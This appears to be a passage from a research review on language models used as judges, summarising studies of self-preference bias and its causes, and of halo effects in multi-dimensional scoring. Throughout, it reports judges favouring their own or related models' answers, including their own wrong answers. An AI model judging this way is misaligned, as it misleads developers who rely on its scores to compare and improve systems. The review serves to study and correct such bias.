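These two results are compatible. Suppose a weak judge's answer is worse in 60 of 100 comparisons and it still picks its own answer in half of those, which gives it 30 undeserved wins. A strong judge's answer might be worse in only 10 comparisons, and it might pick its own answer in 8 of those. The strong judge favours its worse answers at a higher rate, but this distorts the final score less because it has fewer of them. The higher rate matters more in safety checks and on very hard problems, where the cases a strong model gets wrong are the ones people most need it to catch.

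### The two parts of the bias

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, break the bias into parts using three quantities:

- Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is truly better.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those pairs.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.

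Bias is the judge's average probability of voting for itself, minus the share of pairs it deserves to win. The first term is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc and rearranging gives:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first part of the formula is the share of pairs that the judge wrongly awards to itself, and the second is the share that it should award to itself but doesn't. If a judge has Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.5 and LSP = 0.9, it should win 60 out of 100 pairs, and it votes for itself in 54 of those. It should lose the other 40 but votes for itself in 20 of them. It therefore votes for itself 74 times instead of 60, and its bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

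This overall figure can be misleading because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. It also makes guessing look like bias. A judge that flips a coin has no preference for its own answers, but its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. The judge then appears to favour itself by 20 points if its answers are better in 30% of the pairs, and to disfavour itself by the same amount if they are better in 70%.

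Chen, Wei and colleagues looked only at ILSP, under another name. This solves the first problem but not the second, because the coin-flipping judge still votes for half of its own wrong answers. A judge is especially likely to guess in these cases, because most of them are questions it couldn't answer correctly.

### Swapping in a stranger's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. For a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, they found another model whose answer also lost to the rival's. They replaced the judge's answer with that model's and had the judge vote again. The question and the rival's answer stayed the same, but the judge no longer had an answer of its own to favour. If several replacement answers were available, they averaged the votes.

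In the paracetamol example, the judge wrote that the daily limit is 6 g, and the rival correctly wrote 4 g. Suppose the judge votes for its own answer with a probability of 0.50, and would vote for another model's equally wrong answer with a probability of 0.45. Only the difference of 0.05 is self-preference, because the judge would make the rest of the error whoever had written the answer.

If those probabilities held for all 40 pairs that the judge in the earlier example deserved to lose, 18 of its 20 undeserved votes would reflect poor judgement and 2 self-preference. Using a different model as the judge would remove those 2 votes, but most of the other 18 mistakes would remain if the new judge found the questions equally hard.

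### How much of the bias survives

The researchers applied this control to 16 models and 9 datasets. They reproduced the two 2025 studies, the experiment with news summaries, and Mahbub and Feng's study of whether rewording an answer to hide its authorship reduces the bias. On average, poor judgement on hard questions, which they call evaluator uncertainty, accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

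That figure matches the average over the 50 combinations of model and dataset that exclude the news summaries. In these, the judges voted for their own worse answers with an average probability of 39%, compared with 34% for other models' worse answers, so self-preference added about 5 percentage points. Including the news summaries would raise the 89.6% to about 93.5%.

The paper is inconsistent about how many of the earlier findings survive. Its abstract says that 51% of "examples" remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6%" of total self-preference, which makes it sound as if most of the bias survived. The introduction instead gives 89.6% as the share that the control explains away, and adds that 50% of the experiments lose significance and 44% show no bias or a negative one. The main results list 54 combinations of model and dataset, of which 28 (52%) remain significant at the usual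 5% level and 21 (39%) have an excess of zero or below. If no model favoured itself, chance alone would produce about three significant results, so there is real evidence that some of the models do.

The following results show how much it varies:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over a stranger's worse answer (points) | Number of worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (MATH500) | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
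| Llama 3.3 70B, maths (MATH500) | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 41.4% | −2.3 | 1,370 |
| Gemma 2 27B, exam questions (MMLU) | 43.2% | +0.9 | 123 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |

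The first four judges show no significant self-preference, but the last four do. On these tasks, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 9B voted for their own answers when those were worse almost equally often. Nearly all of those votes by the 27B model were ordinary misjudgement, while about half of the 9B model's were self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B is in both groups, so a result for one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

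Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept more of their bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the excess rose steadily from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. This supports Chen, Wei and colleagues' finding that stronger models stick to their mistakes more, though the effect is much smaller than on their original measure.

A model's votes for its own wrong answers aren't always due to self-preference or uncertainty. When Llama 3.1 70B compared its wrong MMLU answers with correct ones from Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, it voted for its own with an average probability of 88.9%, which is too high to be guessing. Against correct answers from GPT-4o, the average was only 26.5%. There was almost no self-preference in either case, because it treated other models' wrong answers in nearly the same way. It may have marked down the small model's answers for their weaker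 explanations, even though the final answers were right.

The small average excess is also evidence against the idea that models are especially bad at spotting their own errors. On most tasks, they were nearly as likely to accept another model's wrong answer to the same question as their own. But different models may lack the same knowledge, and this control cannot separate that from other causes of poor judgement.

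### Are the wrong answers equally wrong?

The control depends on the stand-in being as bad as the judge's own answer, but the matching ensures only that both are worse than the rival's. A strong model's wrong solution might contain one slip in an otherwise convincing argument, while a small model's solution to the same problem might make no sense at all. The judge would then have a good reason to find its own answer more convincing, and the control would count this as self-preference.

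Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by using only the two stand-in models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over maths, exam questions and code, the excess for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points. For Qwen2.5 32B it fell from 11.6 to 3.9, which is about the size of its standard error. Some of the bias that remained in larger models may therefore reflect a difference in quality.

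Another check used only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Qwen2.5 32B still favoured its own version by 11.8 points, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own by 13.5. Since the final answers were identical, these judges must have been responding to the explanation or its wording. This is the best evidence in the study that some self-preference is real. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own model family hardly changed the overall results.

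A mismatch can also hide self-preference. On the news summaries, GPT-4's excess was −17.8 points on CNN/DailyMail and −22.8 on XSUM, but its stand-ins were much newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their summaries could have lost to the rival's and still been clearly better than GPT-4's. So although these results show that the original evidence of bias was weak, the negative scores don't show that GPT-4 was biased against its own work.

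The labels are less certain on open-ended tasks, where other models decided which answer was worse. Three models labelled the translations, truthfulness questions and general requests, and they agreed only moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.68. If these models wrongly marked a judge's good answer as worse, the judge's correct vote for it would look like bias. This may partly explain why the control removed 99% of the measured self-preference in maths but only 68% on questions about truthfulness.

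### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict. They compared judges that gave only a verdict, judges that first reasoned step by step, and models trained to produce long chains of reasoning. The verdict-only judges chose their own wrong answers most often, and the models trained for long reasoning did so least often. Reasoning helped more on maths and code than on MMLU.

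Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step version with five models on three datasets and found it unreliable. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the judge voted for its own wrong answers more often when it reasoned first. The excess over its votes for another model's wrong answers fell in 11 of the 15, but rose sharply in some of the others, such as from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B on maths. The comparison is rough because the two sets of results cover very different numbers of wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues also didn't retest the models trained for long reasoning, which had improved the most in the earlier study.

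### Choosing between equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied pairs of equally good answers rather than answers that deserved to lose. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

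Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, once in each order. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. They compared this with a baseline from pairs of equally good answers by other models, in which they designated one answer in advance and counted how often the judge picked that one both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second:

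| Judge | Picked its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

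Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. A neutral score doesn't necessarily mean a model is a fair judge. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer again when the order of the answers was swapped, so it was choosing by position.

To exclude such cases, Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. In the main test, six of them favoured their own work, four were biased against it, and three were roughly neutral. Yang and colleagues call the first six "Machiavellian Judges", but they only recorded which answers the models chose and found no evidence of a strategy.

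They also found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. For example, DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral, while its successor V3.2 strongly favoured itself. Models that could recognise a better answer weren't always neutral either. This doesn't show that better judges are more biased, because the 13 competent models all scored between 81% and 87% on the clear-cut pairs. With only 100 pairs each, those scores are too close to rank the models reliably.

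Subtracting the baseline mainly corrects for the effect of order. Yang and colleagues say it removes a judge's general taste in style, such as a liking for long answers. But either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, however much it likes long answers. If the judge also tends to write long answers, it will choose its own more often, and the difference will count as self-preference.

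Some judges may also have been responding to small differences in quality between the paired answers. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That is fairly good agreement, given that the researchers chose difficult cases for this test.

The study's breakdown by type of task is unreliable because it is inconsistent with an overall result. Qwen3-235B Thinking has an overall self-preference of 12.4 points, but the text gives values between 33.6 and 54.0 for each of three task types that together make up 86% of the requests.

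### Do the two findings conflict?

Roytburg and colleagues looked at the votes that judges gave to their own worse answers, and attribute about 90% of them to poor judgement rather than authorship. Yang and colleagues find a significant bias in 17 of 20 models after subtracting a baseline. Their 17 models are therefore comparable to the 28 results that remained after Roytburg and colleagues applied their own control, rather than to the 90%.

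Both studies also find that models favour their own work slightly on average, but that the amount varies widely between models. The average excess was about 5 points across Roytburg and colleagues' 50 results. The average self-preference of Yang and colleagues' 20 models was less than 2 points, because the positive and negative values nearly cancelled out. The scales differ, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Neither study supports subtracting the same correction from every judge's score.

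The studies come closest to disagreeing about whether more capable models show more self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that self-preference grew with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, while Yang and colleagues found no general trend across models from many developers. Both findings can be true, since models from different developers differ in their training as well as their size. Neither study gives reason to expect a more capable judge to show less self-preference.

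The same model can favour its own answers on one task and disfavour them on another. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on MMLU, but disfavoured its own answers by 15.1 points when choosing between equally good responses to open-ended requests. On an exam question, a model may favour its own wrong answer because it has learned a wrong fact, whereas a choice between two good sets of cleaning instructions depends more on taste. A developer therefore has to test a judge for self-preference on the kind of task it will grade.

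## What makes a model favour its own work?

If a judge votes for its own wrong answer more readily than for another model's equally wrong one, something about that answer must be influencing it. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and each one points to a different remedy:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises its own text | Disguising the text reduces the bias | Reword the answers |
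| The judge likes text it finds predictable | It favours predictable text by any author | Paraphrase the answers into less familiar wording |
| The judge reacts to a label naming the author | The bias follows the label, even a false one | Hide the names |
| The judge shares the generator's standards and blind spots | The bias survives rewording and extends to related models | Use a judge from another model family |

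These explanations overlap, so they are hard to test separately. For example, a model's own text is usually predictable to it, and related models may share both a writing style and a set of mistakes.

### Recognising its own text

Panickssery and colleagues asked models which of two news summaries they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The researchers then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised the models' accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

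As the researchers point out, this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They ruled out one alternative, that training had made the models write better summaries, because judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and the results fell on the same line. Recognition could explain this, but so could a third factor that affects both scores, such as how decisively a model chooses between any two texts.

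Preference could make a model seem to recognise its own work. A model that can't tell which of two texts it wrote may name the one it thinks is better, as models did in an earlier test cited in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance at saying which of ten models wrote a text. Picking from ten models is harder than choosing between two texts, so this result doesn't rule out recognition in pairwise comparison.

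A more direct test is to disguise the text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then compared its answer with another model's, where only one of the two was correct. When the judge's own answer was wrong, self-recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63.

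The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became less likely to recognise their own answers and to vote for them when they were wrong. For four additional judges, accuracy on these pairs rose by 3.2 to 6.7 points. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human raters saw no difference in quality. So the judges were responding to something in their own wording.

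It's less clear that recognition was responsible. Mistral Small 24B's judging improved the most of the four models, yet its recognition accuracy was only 8.3% before the synonyms were swapped in and 7.1% after. In a smaller test with restyled computer code, Llama 3.3 70B's judging accuracy against GPT-3.5 rose from 22.7% to 54.6%, while its recognition accuracy stayed at about 14%. Swapping in synonyms also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so these results fit the predictability explanation at least as well.

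### Preferring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that a judge can favour its own work without recognising it as its own. Their explanation uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Perplexity is low when the model gives each word a high probability based on the words before it. A model writes by choosing words it considers probable, so its own output usually has low perplexity for it. A judge that favours low-perplexity text will therefore tend to favour its own output.

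Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers treat the 52-point gap as self-preference, but this is probably an overestimate. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the exceptions may include many close calls and some voter mistakes.

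To test their explanation, they measured perplexity for six open models and compared each judge's choices with the human votes. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For those four, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, so authorship seemed to make little difference once perplexity was taken into account.

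The main weakness in Wataoka and colleagues' evidence is that they couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, and the six models they could test were much weaker. They later found that newer Llama models also favoured predictable text more than people did, but they had no human votes on those models' own answers. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference among answers of similarly low perplexity.

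If predictability matters, a judge should also favour answers from other models in its family, because models in the same family tend to write alike. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge assessed its own output. The researchers compared the support each family's answers received from the judge in that family with the average support from the other three judges.

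The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, and the other judges gave them 42.1%, so the family advantage was 7.6 points. The Yi judge's results alone wouldn't have shown this, because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four families' and the Yi judge supported the others' slightly more. All four families had an advantage, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for human judgements of quality on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the advantage.

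Answers from a judge's own family were also much more predictable to it. It gave a typical token in them a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant.

Predictability may not cause 61% of the bias, because similar training could make a related model's answer both more predictable to the judge and closer to the judge's standard for a good answer. To separate these effects, researchers would need to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

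### Telling the judge who wrote it

A label directly identifies the author to the judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of labels on material with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

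The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but most other judges also rated them highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then only 0.003 points. They also found no significant self-preference in a separate analysis that kept all ten judges.

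For the label test, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that it had scored about equally. They showed the judge each selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own. The effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality, which measures how much the story ideas depend on one another.

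All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how far each label moved their scores from the unlabelled ones:

| Judges | "Own" label | "Other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-35B | Raised scores | Lowered scores |
| Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Raised scores | No significant change |
| GPT-5.5 | No significant change | Lowered scores |
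| Llama 4 Maverick | Lowered scores | Lowered scores more |

The true author made almost no difference (0.02 points), partly because the researchers had matched the selections using each judge's own unlabelled scores, which would already have balanced out any favouritism in those scores. The earlier test without labels is better evidence against hidden self-preference.

Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. Labelling the same proposals as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

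The researchers also argue that their unlabelled test is evidence against the predictability explanation, because each judge should have found its own pattern of choices familiar. This is weaker evidence than measuring perplexity directly. People wrote all the sentences, so a model's own selection may not have been much more predictable to it than other selections.

### Eight judges rank the same medical answers

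*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference was common even when judges saw no labels showing which model wrote each answer, so labels can't explain it in those cases. The study used much newer models than most earlier studies did. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, presented in random order. It scored them on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

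To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer. If the seven other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the self-preference for that answer is 4 − 2 = 2 places. A strong answer doesn't raise this number by itself, because the other judges will rank it highly too.

Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average:

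| Judge | Average rank of its answers (all judges) | Self-preference (places) | Change when names were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.08 |
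| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | −0.06 |

Counting wins would miss the bias of the two Qwen models, which ranked their own answers below most of the others but still higher than the outside judges did. Claude Opus 5's score of 0.97 may understate its bias, because the outside judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0. It could move them up by only about one place, and it did so almost every time.

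Naming the model that wrote each answer on 200 of the questions slightly reduced average self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This result may differ from that of the label experiment because the labels were different. Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was its own, while Ansari and colleagues showed model names, and a judge may not recognise its own. The medical judges also had eight full answers to compare, which may have reduced the labels' influence.

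The scoring criteria didn't cause the bias either. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, without any criteria, self-preference averaged 1.26 places. It also appeared in 200 simulated consultations with patients, where it averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

Like the test by Yang and colleagues, this method controls for the quality of an answer but not for a judge's taste. If GPT-5.6 Sol rewards a kind of warning that it also tends to write, the measure counts this as self-preference even if Sol is right to reward it. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were right. Each model answered each question only once, and the researchers ran each judging condition only once.

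### Shared standards and blind spots

Ansari and colleagues also found that, on average, the two judges from a model family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that each answer came from one of those two judges, so the figure doesn't separate favouring a related model's work from favouring one's own.

If the author had favoured the answer and its relative had been neutral, their average bias would have been about 0.6 places. From the two published averages, we can calculate that the relative favoured the answer by about 1.2 places and the author by about 1.4. The two models in a family therefore seem to share most of the bias in this study. Self-recognition could explain this only if models often mistake a relative's text for their own.

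After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured output from their own model families, but it did not find this in Llama or Mistral judges.

A model may favour its own answers simply because it agrees with them. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper by Panickssery and colleagues suggested that a judge implicitly answers the question itself, then checks whether the answer it is judging matches. Two copies of the same model will agree more often than two different models, including when they are wrong, so a judge can favour its own wrong answer without recognising it as its own.

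Mahbub and Feng found some support for this when they tried a stronger disguise. They had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. If the bias depended only on style, this should have removed it. Instead, judges identified their own answers and voted for their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that without a difference in style, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. Paraphrasing may also have weakened some of the rivals' arguments.

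They then tested whether style could outweigh a model's original opinion. The judge saw its own chosen option with the rival's explanation, and the rival's option with an explanation the judge had written. With this pairing, the three larger models became more likely to choose the rival's option when it was correct, while the two smaller ones became less likely to. So style can sometimes outweigh the original opinion, at least in larger models.

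Some of this isn't self-preference in the strict sense, because a judge with a mistaken belief can accept the same wrong answer from anyone. But some judges tested by Roytburg and colleagues preferred their own answer to another with the same wrong conclusion. Shared beliefs can't explain that preference, but shared standards might, because the two answers can still differ in their reasoning, level of detail and presentation.

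A model's standards depend partly on how its developer trained its character. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters judge the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Sharing a model family with the writer also didn't help a judge recognise the character behind a story. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one person's forum post and stories have no correct answer to check the scores against.

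### Choosing a remedy

Hiding names is easy and worth doing, especially when software would otherwise label a text as the judge's own. But every judge in the medical study favoured its own answers without seeing any names, so hiding them is not enough.

Light rewording has better support as a way to reduce the bias. When Mahbub and Feng applied their two-word change to all the judges' answers, right and wrong, six of nine judges became more accurate overall. But DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 points, because a judge that chooses its own answers less often will also reject some that are correct. Heavier paraphrasing is riskier, as their second experiment showed, and can change the content the judge is supposed to assess.

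Warning the judge about its bias may have no effect. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on news summaries, and none of the biased verdicts changed. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it judged reversed up to 97% of those verdicts, but also overturned many correct ones.

The evidence best supports using a judge from a different family, because this addresses shared style and shared beliefs as well as a model's recognition of its own work. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave a Qwen2.5 72B judge misleading cues and had a second model check its verdicts. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, a checker from the Qwen family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o did better than the Qwen checker on three of the four types of cue, though it may have been a stronger checker regardless of family.

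A new judge has its own preferences, so it also has to be unrelated to the competing models. If a developer comparing GPT and Claude answers replaces a GPT judge with a Claude judge, the advantage may just pass from GPT to Claude.

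## Does scoring several dimensions separately give better judgements?

A developer can keep the same judge but have it give separate scores for aspects of quality such as accuracy, clarity and completeness. This is called multi-dimensional scoring, and it helps only if the scores measure different things.

### From one score to several

The developer first chooses the dimensions and defines a scale for each. SummEval, a collection of news summaries that researchers often use to test judges, has four dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5:

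- Relevance: the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Coherence: the sentences build into a well-organised whole.
- Fluency: the grammar, spelling and choice of words are good.

The developer then decides whether to put all the dimensions in one prompt or give each its own, and whether the judge should write a comment before each score. Finally, a program can combine the scores into one:

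overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give the plain average.

Scoring the paracetamol answer 9 for clarity and 2 for accuracy would show that the problem is accuracy. The judging task also becomes less vague, because the weights set in advance how much each dimension counts. A low score with a comment gives the generator something specific to fix.

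Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From First Draft to Final Insight*, tested this last use. GPT-4o commented on 208 student quiz answers, using six prompts. It then rated each comment on several dimensions and rewrote it using suggestions drawn from the ratings. The researchers looked for four elements in each comment: a criticism, a strength, advice for next time and encouragement to take charge of one's own learning. The share of comments with all four rose from 28% to 98%.

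Some of the first prompts didn't mention these elements, so part of the gain may come from asking for them, as Huang and colleagues found with Self-Refine. But the ratings probably contributed to the gain too, because two of the six prompts already described the teaching framework that the elements come from, and only 21% and 63% of the resulting comments had all four.

### How one impression spreads across several scores

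Suppose a summary reads beautifully but gets important facts wrong. It deserves 5 for fluency and 2 for accuracy. The table shows two ways in which a judge's overall impression could distort these scores:

| | Fluency | Accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved scores | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Fluency raises the accuracy score | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Both scores move towards the overall impression | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

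In the second row, the average is a full point too high, so this summary would beat a plainer one that deserves 4 on both dimensions. Someone reading the two scores might assume that the judge had checked two things, but the accuracy score mostly repeats the fluency score. In the third row, the average is correct, but the factual errors look minor, so the scores are less useful for diagnosis.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem in human ratings in 1920, and it became known as the halo effect. It is hard to measure because good qualities often go together. A student who writes complex sentences may also argue logically, so similar scores on both dimensions don't prove that one score influenced the other.

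### A test for leakage

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, propose CorrGap, a measure meant to separate leakage from these real links. If fluency influences a judge's accuracy scores, it does little harm when a summary is as accurate as it is fluent, and the most harm when the two differ. A judge with this problem should therefore agree with human raters less often about texts that are good on one dimension and poor on another.

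CorrGap for accuracy takes five steps:

1. Collect texts with human scores on every dimension, and have the judge score their accuracy.
2. Convert each human score to a percentile, which shows where the text ranks on that dimension. This makes the dimensions comparable even if raters gave almost every text a 5 for fluency.
3. For each text, find the difference between its accuracy percentile and the average of its other percentiles, ignoring the sign.
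4. Take all the texts with the same human accuracy score. Put the half with the largest differences in an "uneven" group and the rest in an "even" group. Do this for every accuracy score, so that both groups have the same mix of scores.
5. In each group, calculate the correlation between the judge's accuracy scores and the human ones. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations.

If the correlation is 0.55 in the even group and 0.30 in the uneven group, CorrGap is 0.25. A judge that scores accuracy independently should have a CorrGap close to zero. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Li and Chaturvedi also split the texts at random 1,000 times.

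They tested CorrGap on FactScore, a method that breaks a summary into small factual claims and counts how many the article supports. Fluency is unlikely to influence such a count. With three models as checkers, FactScore's CorrGap was between 0.05 and 0.06, which was not statistically significant. When the same models explained and then scored consistency in the usual way, CorrGap was between 0.12 and 0.22, and all three results were significant.

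Mistakes by the human raters could also produce a gap. If a rater gives a text the wrong accuracy score, that text will tend to look uneven, so the uneven group could contain more of these mistakes. Even a perfect judge would then seem less accurate on that group. This probably isn't the main cause, because human raters agreed about equally well in both groups. The same mistakes would also have made FactScore seem less accurate on the uneven group.

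Li and Chaturvedi then applied CorrGap to ten models that explained each score before giving it. On SummEval, the models' average gap across the four dimensions ranged from 0.20 to 0.30, and nine of the ten had a significant gap on every dimension. The average gaps were smaller for chat replies (0.09 to 0.17) and stories (0.08 to 0.13). Wherever a gap was significant, the judge agreed less with people about the uneven texts, as the leakage explanation predicts.

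A more accurate judge wasn't necessarily more independent. Llama 3.3 70B's scores correlated better with human scores than those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (0.42 against 0.27 on average), but the 70B model also had a slightly larger CorrGap (0.18 against 0.17).

### Do models show more halo than people?

Human raters show the halo effect too, so a model with this flaw could still be no worse than the people it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared models with human raters in a pre-registered study, meaning the hypotheses and planned analysis were recorded before data collection began. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on five competencies worth 200 points each.

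To measure halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli then checked whether a judge that scored an essay higher than predicted on one competency also did so on the others. The average correlation between these deviations was 0.26 for the language models and 0.15 for trained human raters, but the human raters had scored different essays, in English, on different dimensions.

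A later check removed this mismatch. Eleven of the models scored the same English essays as the human raters, on the same dimensions, and one analysis covered both groups. The result reversed:

| | Models (range) | Models (median) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The study found no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained people, but it doesn't establish that they show less. Sunkavalli added the check, which wasn't in the registered plan, only after seeing the first result. The measure also depends heavily on which raters are analysed together. The human raters' values were between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed with the models.

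One possible reason is that eleven models outweigh two people in the estimate of each essay's overall quality. If a person thinks an essay is better than the models do, all of that person's sub-scores will be higher than predicted, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. None of this conflicts with the CorrGap results, which show that leakage exists but don't compare its size in models and people.

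The same study also shows that adding up dimension scores doesn't remove a consistent bias. On the 1,000-point ENEM scale, the models' average totals ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each of the five competencies about 38 points too low on average, so the errors added up instead of cancelling out.

### One prompt or several?

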